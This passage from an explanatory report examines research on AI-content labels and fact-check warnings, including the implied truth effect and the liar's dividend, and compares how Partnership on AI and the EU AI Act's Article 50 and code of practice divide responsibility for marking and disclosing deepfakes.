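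The Algorithm connects Clark and Lewandowsky's findings to the photo, but nobody seems to have measured whether the photo affected opinions of Levy Armstrong. The photo may well influence a juror less than a confession would, because tears don't bear directly on whether someone committed a crime, but it may have more effect on people's view of her character. Don Moynihan, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, told the Daily Herald that the alteration was meant to demean her.

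The experiments also tested warnings under more favourable conditions than those on X. Participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's study read the warning before they watched the video, whereas many people on X must have seen the picture before anyone had written a note.

### What an AI label changes

Platforms seldom tell viewers that a particular picture is false. More often they add a general label such as "AI-generated", and researchers have tested these labels on much larger samples.

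In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), 3,861 British adults read a news article about a proposed policy. They were selected at random from the population, which makes the results easier to generalise. Half of them saw a label describing the text as AI-generated. The label lowered their ratings of the article's accuracy and their interest in the policy, but here too it made no detectable difference to their opinion on the underlying matter, in this case whether they supported the policy. That may be reasonable, because an AI-written article can describe a good policy correctly.

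The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels that describe how an item was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, and warnings about harm were better suited to discouraging sharing.

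For the arrest photo, the warning "edited with AI" would therefore probably have been weaker than "this picture falsely shows her crying". The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) used something close to the second. It showed both versions of the photo side by side and marked the altered one with a red box and a line. The marks are part of the picture, so they remain in screenshots.

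Wittenberg and colleagues tested only pictures that were both AI-generated and misleading. As *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out, their test therefore couldn't show how labels affect people's responses to harmless AI pictures or to genuine photos with false captions. The 2025 study tested those cases on more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated pictures, as intended. But they also made people more doubtful of true claims that came with labelled AI pictures, and more willing to believe false claims that came with genuine, unlabelled photos.

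Participants apparently used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the picture was true, although it described only how the picture was made. An old photo of a real flood would pass that test even if its caption named the wrong city.

### How labels affect everything without one

The last of those side effects resembles one from earlier research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, including Rand, asked 1,568 people which news headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, a second saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and a third saw such warnings plus "true" labels on some of the true headlines. The table gives the proportion of false headlines that people would consider sharing.

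| | No labels | Warnings only | Warnings and "true" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a warning | – | 16% | 14% |
| False headlines without one | 30% | 36% | 27% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that carried them, but people became more willing to share the false headlines without warnings. They seem to have assumed that somebody had checked those too.

A platform that labels too few false stories could therefore increase the total amount of sharing. If it labels a share $\ell$ of them, the average is $16\ell + 36(1-\ell)$ percent. This is below the original 30% only if

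$$\ell > \frac{36-30}{36-16} = 0.3$$

so the platform would have to catch about three in ten just to break even. This assumes that the side effect is equally strong however many labels people see, and it probably weakens when labels are rare. The headlines also carried warnings about falsehood, not AI labels. Still, the platforms in Indicator's October 2025 test labelled only about three in ten AI posts, so they would barely break even if AI labels work in a similar way.

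Explaining the system to viewers may not solve this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect persists even after researchers tell participants how the labelling works. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when readers thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. A label's effect thus depends partly on what people believe about the items around it.

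In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, adding "true" labels removed the problem, and people were slightly less willing to share unlabelled false headlines than when there were no labels at all. This is an argument for signed records, which can support genuine material as well as expose fakes, provided people understand them.

The main early test of this was not very encouraging. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain, with and without a display of the picture's history. One of the researchers, Andy Parsons of Adobe, is a leading advocate of such records. The display often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that a picture combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants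 also stopped believing honest pictures, because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture.

An accurate edit history for Noem's photo would have listed the blur over the officer's face. A viewer who took "edited" to mean "false" would then have rejected the photo, even though it was the version that showed Levy Armstrong's expression correctly.

### The liar's dividend

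Warnings about fakes can also help people who want to discredit genuine evidence. The more the public knows about convincing fakes, the easier it becomes for someone caught on a real recording to claim that it is fake. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called this the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*.

During the 2024 presidential campaign, Donald Trump said that his opponent Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photo of one of her rallies. The crowd was real, and reporters had been there. A claim like this benefits the person making it even if it only leaves supporters unsure.

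Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured what politicians gain by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw one of two invented responses in which the politician dismissed the story this way. One stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters to rally round.

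Both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal, and support rose among voters of more than one party. They also worked better than apologising or staying silent. But the denials had little effect when participants had watched a video. They didn't lower general trust in the media.

The video result is reassuring but may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video of a public figure. Viewers in 2026 have much better reason to think a scandalous clip could be fake, so a denial that failed in the study might now succeed. Testing this would take a new experiment.

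A party that publishes fakes can also make its own genuine material less believable. Farid warned of this after the arrest photo, asking why anyone should now trust the White House's pictures of Venezuelan drug boats. Earlier that month, journalists had hesitated over a photo Trump posted of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, and The New York Times found AI detection tools of little help, according to Poynter.

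Fact-checkers can expose a fake by finding the original, which worked well for the arrest photo. This is less useful when someone falsely claims that a genuine recording is fake, because the recording has no earlier version to compare it with. Its defenders need an independent record of the same event, like the video that Levy Armstrong's husband happened to film.

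## Toolmakers and distributors: how the EU and industry divide responsibility

People who saw the altered arrest photo on X got their warning from other users, not from the platform or the maker of any editing tool. Pang and colleagues' model has no role for either. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, news organisations, academics and civil society groups, makes recommendations for both in a voluntary framework. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers toolmakers and some of their users and largely excludes distributors.

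### Builders, creators and distributors

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) contains 20 recommendations, most of them addressed to builders, creators, or distributors and publishers.

Builders are toolmakers in a broad sense, including open-source developers, academic researchers and app stores. Partnership on AI wants them to explain the risks of their tools, mark what the tools produce, and publish rules of use and try to enforce them. It also wants the output to be as easy as possible for forensic tools to detect, "without stifling innovation in photorealism". These two aims conflict, since more realistic output tends to be harder to detect.

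The two schemes use the word "creator" differently. In VGMShield, the creator is the photographer who posts the snowy road, while in the framework it is the person who makes the crash video, whom VGMShield calls the modifier. The framework's creators need not be malicious, because it also covers art, satire and education. They include people who commission synthetic media as well as those who make it, so both Kramer and Carpenter would count as creators of the Biden robocall, without anyone having to decide which of them was the real modifier.

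Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when knowing about them would change how people see the content, and explain how they obtained consent from the people shown. The photographer has no role, and the depicted person appears only as someone whose consent others should get.

For distributors, the framework separates organisations that choose what they publish, such as newspapers, from platforms that mostly host other people's material. Both should disclose synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. A newspaper that ran the crash video by mistake should promptly correct the error. A platform should look for harmful synthetic media and label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. The recommendations also cover harms that don't depend on deception, such as non-consensual intimate images, which can do damage without looking realistic.

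"Confidently" leaves platforms a lot of room, because a platform that seldom looks for marks will seldom detect anything with confidence.

Organisations that formally join agree to contribute a case example or analysis every year. The Partnership on AI doesn't audit or certify them. In the FAQ for the web version of its *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the Partnership compares the document to "a constitution, not a set of laws". A company's own case example can show how it handled a difficult decision, but not how often it follows the recommendations.

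### Article 50 and its exceptions

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider, or toolmaker, develops an AI system or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses the system, unless the use is personal and non-professional, so only some modifiers are deployers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that one organisation can be both, for example if it builds its own generator and makes deepfakes with it.

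Providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, and must make sure people can detect that the content is AI-generated or altered. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. This exemption would probably cover removing a speck of dirt from a photo, but it would not cover turning a road into a crash scene.

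Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The crash video qualifies even if nobody in it is identifiable, because it shows a real road. Intent doesn't matter, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026. An advertising agency that makes a realistic deepfake must label it even if it doesn't intend to fool anyone.

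The disclosure duty doesn't apply to uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If a European ministry had used AI to add tears to an arrest photo and called the result a meme, it would still have had to disclose the alteration, and it could have used this lighter form of disclosure only if the satire was evident.

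A separate rule requires publishers to disclose when AI wrote text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception doesn't cover deepfakes, which need a label even if an editor has approved them.

### What applies in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to disclose deepfakes, and providers have had to mark the output of any generator they newly put on the EU market. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also introduced the nudification ban, moved the marking deadline for older generators from that date to 2 December. The extension applied only to marking, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out, so deepfake disclosure was never postponed. Both duties are now in full force.

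Nobody has to label content that was already public before 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). An unmarked crash video from last winter can therefore keep circulating without anyone breaching Article 50.

The European Commission approved the text of its final guidelines on 20 July. Under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. By November, the web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed them as adopted and offered nearly all the translations. The duties come from the Act and did not depend on the guidelines' adoption.

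Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The EU's AI Office generally supervises companies that build a service on their own general-purpose model, including the largest toolmakers. National authorities supervise most of the others.

### What the code of practice requires

Article 50 doesn't specify how to mark a video. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) provides the details, with one part for providers and one for deployers. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, all independent experts, led the drafting.

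Providers that sign the code must generally add two marks to images, video and audio, because no single technique yet meets all of the Act's requirements. One is digitally signed metadata stating that the content is AI-generated or altered, and the other is an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name a standard for the metadata, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA's standard the only one that meets the criteria.

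Providers must also offer a free way to check for their marks, and must open it to the public if the public may see the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but may never charge journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. Where feasible, the result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. This information would have helped The Intercept's reporters understand Gemini's conflicting answers about the arrest photo.

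A journalist with a clip of unknown origin may still have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make checking easier, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the file that identifies which detector to use.

The marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots and filming of a screen, as far as feasible. Providers must also test them against deliberate removal and forgery. But the code sets no minimum score, and until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own. A provider could therefore choose tests that its watermark passes easily, although the authorities can ask for its documentation and for access to the marking and detection tools.

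Detectors that look for traces of generation in unmarked files, as VGMShield's does, are optional. Bontcheva and colleagues report that such detectors were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements when the code came out. This fits the weak results Pang and colleagues found in tests on unfamiliar generators. Providers may restrict detection results to verified experts, so ordinary consumers might not see them.

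Under the code, providers should also keep existing metadata marks on material that users upload, where feasible. In the snowy-road case, this may not require them to carry the photographer's signed record over into the crash video, because the glossary defines marking as something added to AI-generated or altered content, and the record belongs to an ordinary photo.

Deployers that sign must put a label with the letters "AI" on a deepfake where viewers can see it immediately, without clicking. The EU provides a free icon. An audio deepfake must normally open with a spoken disclaimer, which would have exposed Kramer's robocall as fake. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to add what the AI changed, such as a face. They also stress that the label describes where the content came from, not whether it is trustworthy. Participants in labelling experiments tended to miss this distinction.

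The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the code as adding no obligations to the AI Act. Companies that sign can use it to show compliance, but signing is not conclusive proof. Those that don't sign must justify their own methods and may get more questions from the authorities.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code of practice (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, Runway, ElevenLabs or ByteDance, whose tools all appear in earlier examples. These companies must still mark their output, but they can do so without signing. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026), Google names ElevenLabs among the AI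 companies it works with, apparently on its SynthID watermark.

### The snowy road under three schemes

The table follows the photo from the photographer to the driver who sees the crash video. The recommendations in the Partnership on AI column are voluntary.

| Step | Three-party model | Partnership on AI | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photographer posts the road photo | Creator: can protect the photo | No role | No duty |
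| A company offers the video generator | No separate role | Builder: should mark output and set rules of use | Provider: must mark output and make it detectable |
| An agency makes the crash video for a client | Modifier | Creator: should disclose that it is synthetic | Deployer: must disclose the deepfake |
| A private person makes it at home | Modifier | Creator: should disclose that it is synthetic | No duty if the use is purely personal |
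| A platform carries it | No separate role | Distributor: should label what it confidently detects and act on harmful content | No duty |
| A news site republishes it | No separate role | Publisher: should label it clearly and correct mistakes | Probably no duty, unless the site made or altered the clip with AI |
| A driver sees it | Consumer: can use detection and source tracing | Audience for the disclosures | No duty; deployers must inform viewers by the time they first see it |

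Article 50 places duties only on the toolmaker and the professional modifier. Pang and colleagues built their defences for the photographer and the driver, who have no duties under the article. The two schemes therefore fit together fairly well, but neither gives the platform a role. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage platforms to preserve metadata and to offer a label when people upload content. Very large platforms do have a general duty to reduce risks under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

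### Who will label a fake that is meant to deceive?

Someone who makes a fake crash to frighten drivers is unlikely to label it "AI". The organisations that have signed up to label deepfakes include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania, which are unlikely to fake emergencies. A fine deters a malicious modifier only if the authorities can find him and make him pay, and Kramer has refused to pay even though investigators found him.

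A defender of the law can reply that the provider's duty doesn't depend on the user's honesty. Suppose someone makes the crash video as a joke for three friends, and one of them forwards it to a local traffic group as real. The maker had no duty to label the video and no reason to remove a watermark. If the generator marks everything by default, the video reaches the group with its watermark intact, and a platform or a suspicious driver can check it. The watermark would also stay in place if the maker wanted to deceive people but wouldn't take much trouble to do it.

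Some evidence supports this reply. In March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in Indicator's test that came from OpenAI's models, which suggests that default marks can work when platforms read them. The Grok episode suggests that opportunists are common, since the number of images fell sharply once people had to pay. People put off by a fee might not bother to remove a watermark either, although instructions for removing one may be free, like the online tutorials for Sora's visible logo.

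How many fakes end up with a label depends on three parties:

$$L = p \times q \times r$$

Here $p$ is the share of synthetic clips that come from tools that add marks, $q$ is the share of those whose marks the user leaves intact, and $r$ is the share of clips with intact marks that the distributor labels. Suppose that $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.9 for ordinary users. In Indicator's March test, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, and Instagram labelled 14%. Using those figures for $r$,

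$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.67 \approx 0.48 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.14 \approx 0.10$$

so about half of the clips would get a label on the better platforms and a tenth on Instagram. For people who set out to deceive, $p$ and $q$ would be much lower. If they were 0.3 and 0.4, even the better platforms would label only about 8% of the clips.

The values of $p$ and $q$ are invented, but the formula shows a gap in the law. Article 50 should raise $p$ by making more toolmakers add marks, and the requirement for robust marks should raise $q$. But the article places no duty on the distributor, who determines $r$. The Post's test showed that platforms can delete a toolmaker's record.

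A low $r$ matters less if viewers can check a clip themselves, which is the purpose of the free tools. But Indicator found few reliable detectors in August 2026. Viewers would also need a reason to check, and the people in the traffic group may have none.

Open models are the other weak point, since a modifier can skip a watermark that a separate program adds. Building the watermark into the model would make this harder, but Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage model developers to do so. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation advising users not to remove metadata marks is enough. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, criticised the second draft's requirements for open models as too weak. It also wanted stronger rules on public reporting, but the final code doesn't require providers to publish their test results.

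The last deadline for marking passed on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to compare results before and after the law. Repeating Indicator's test in 2027 would show whether platforms read more of the marks, but not how often people who want to deceive avoid or remove them. To measure that, researchers would need to collect fakes that had already misled people, such as those fact-checkers gather, and look for marks in the earliest copies they could find.
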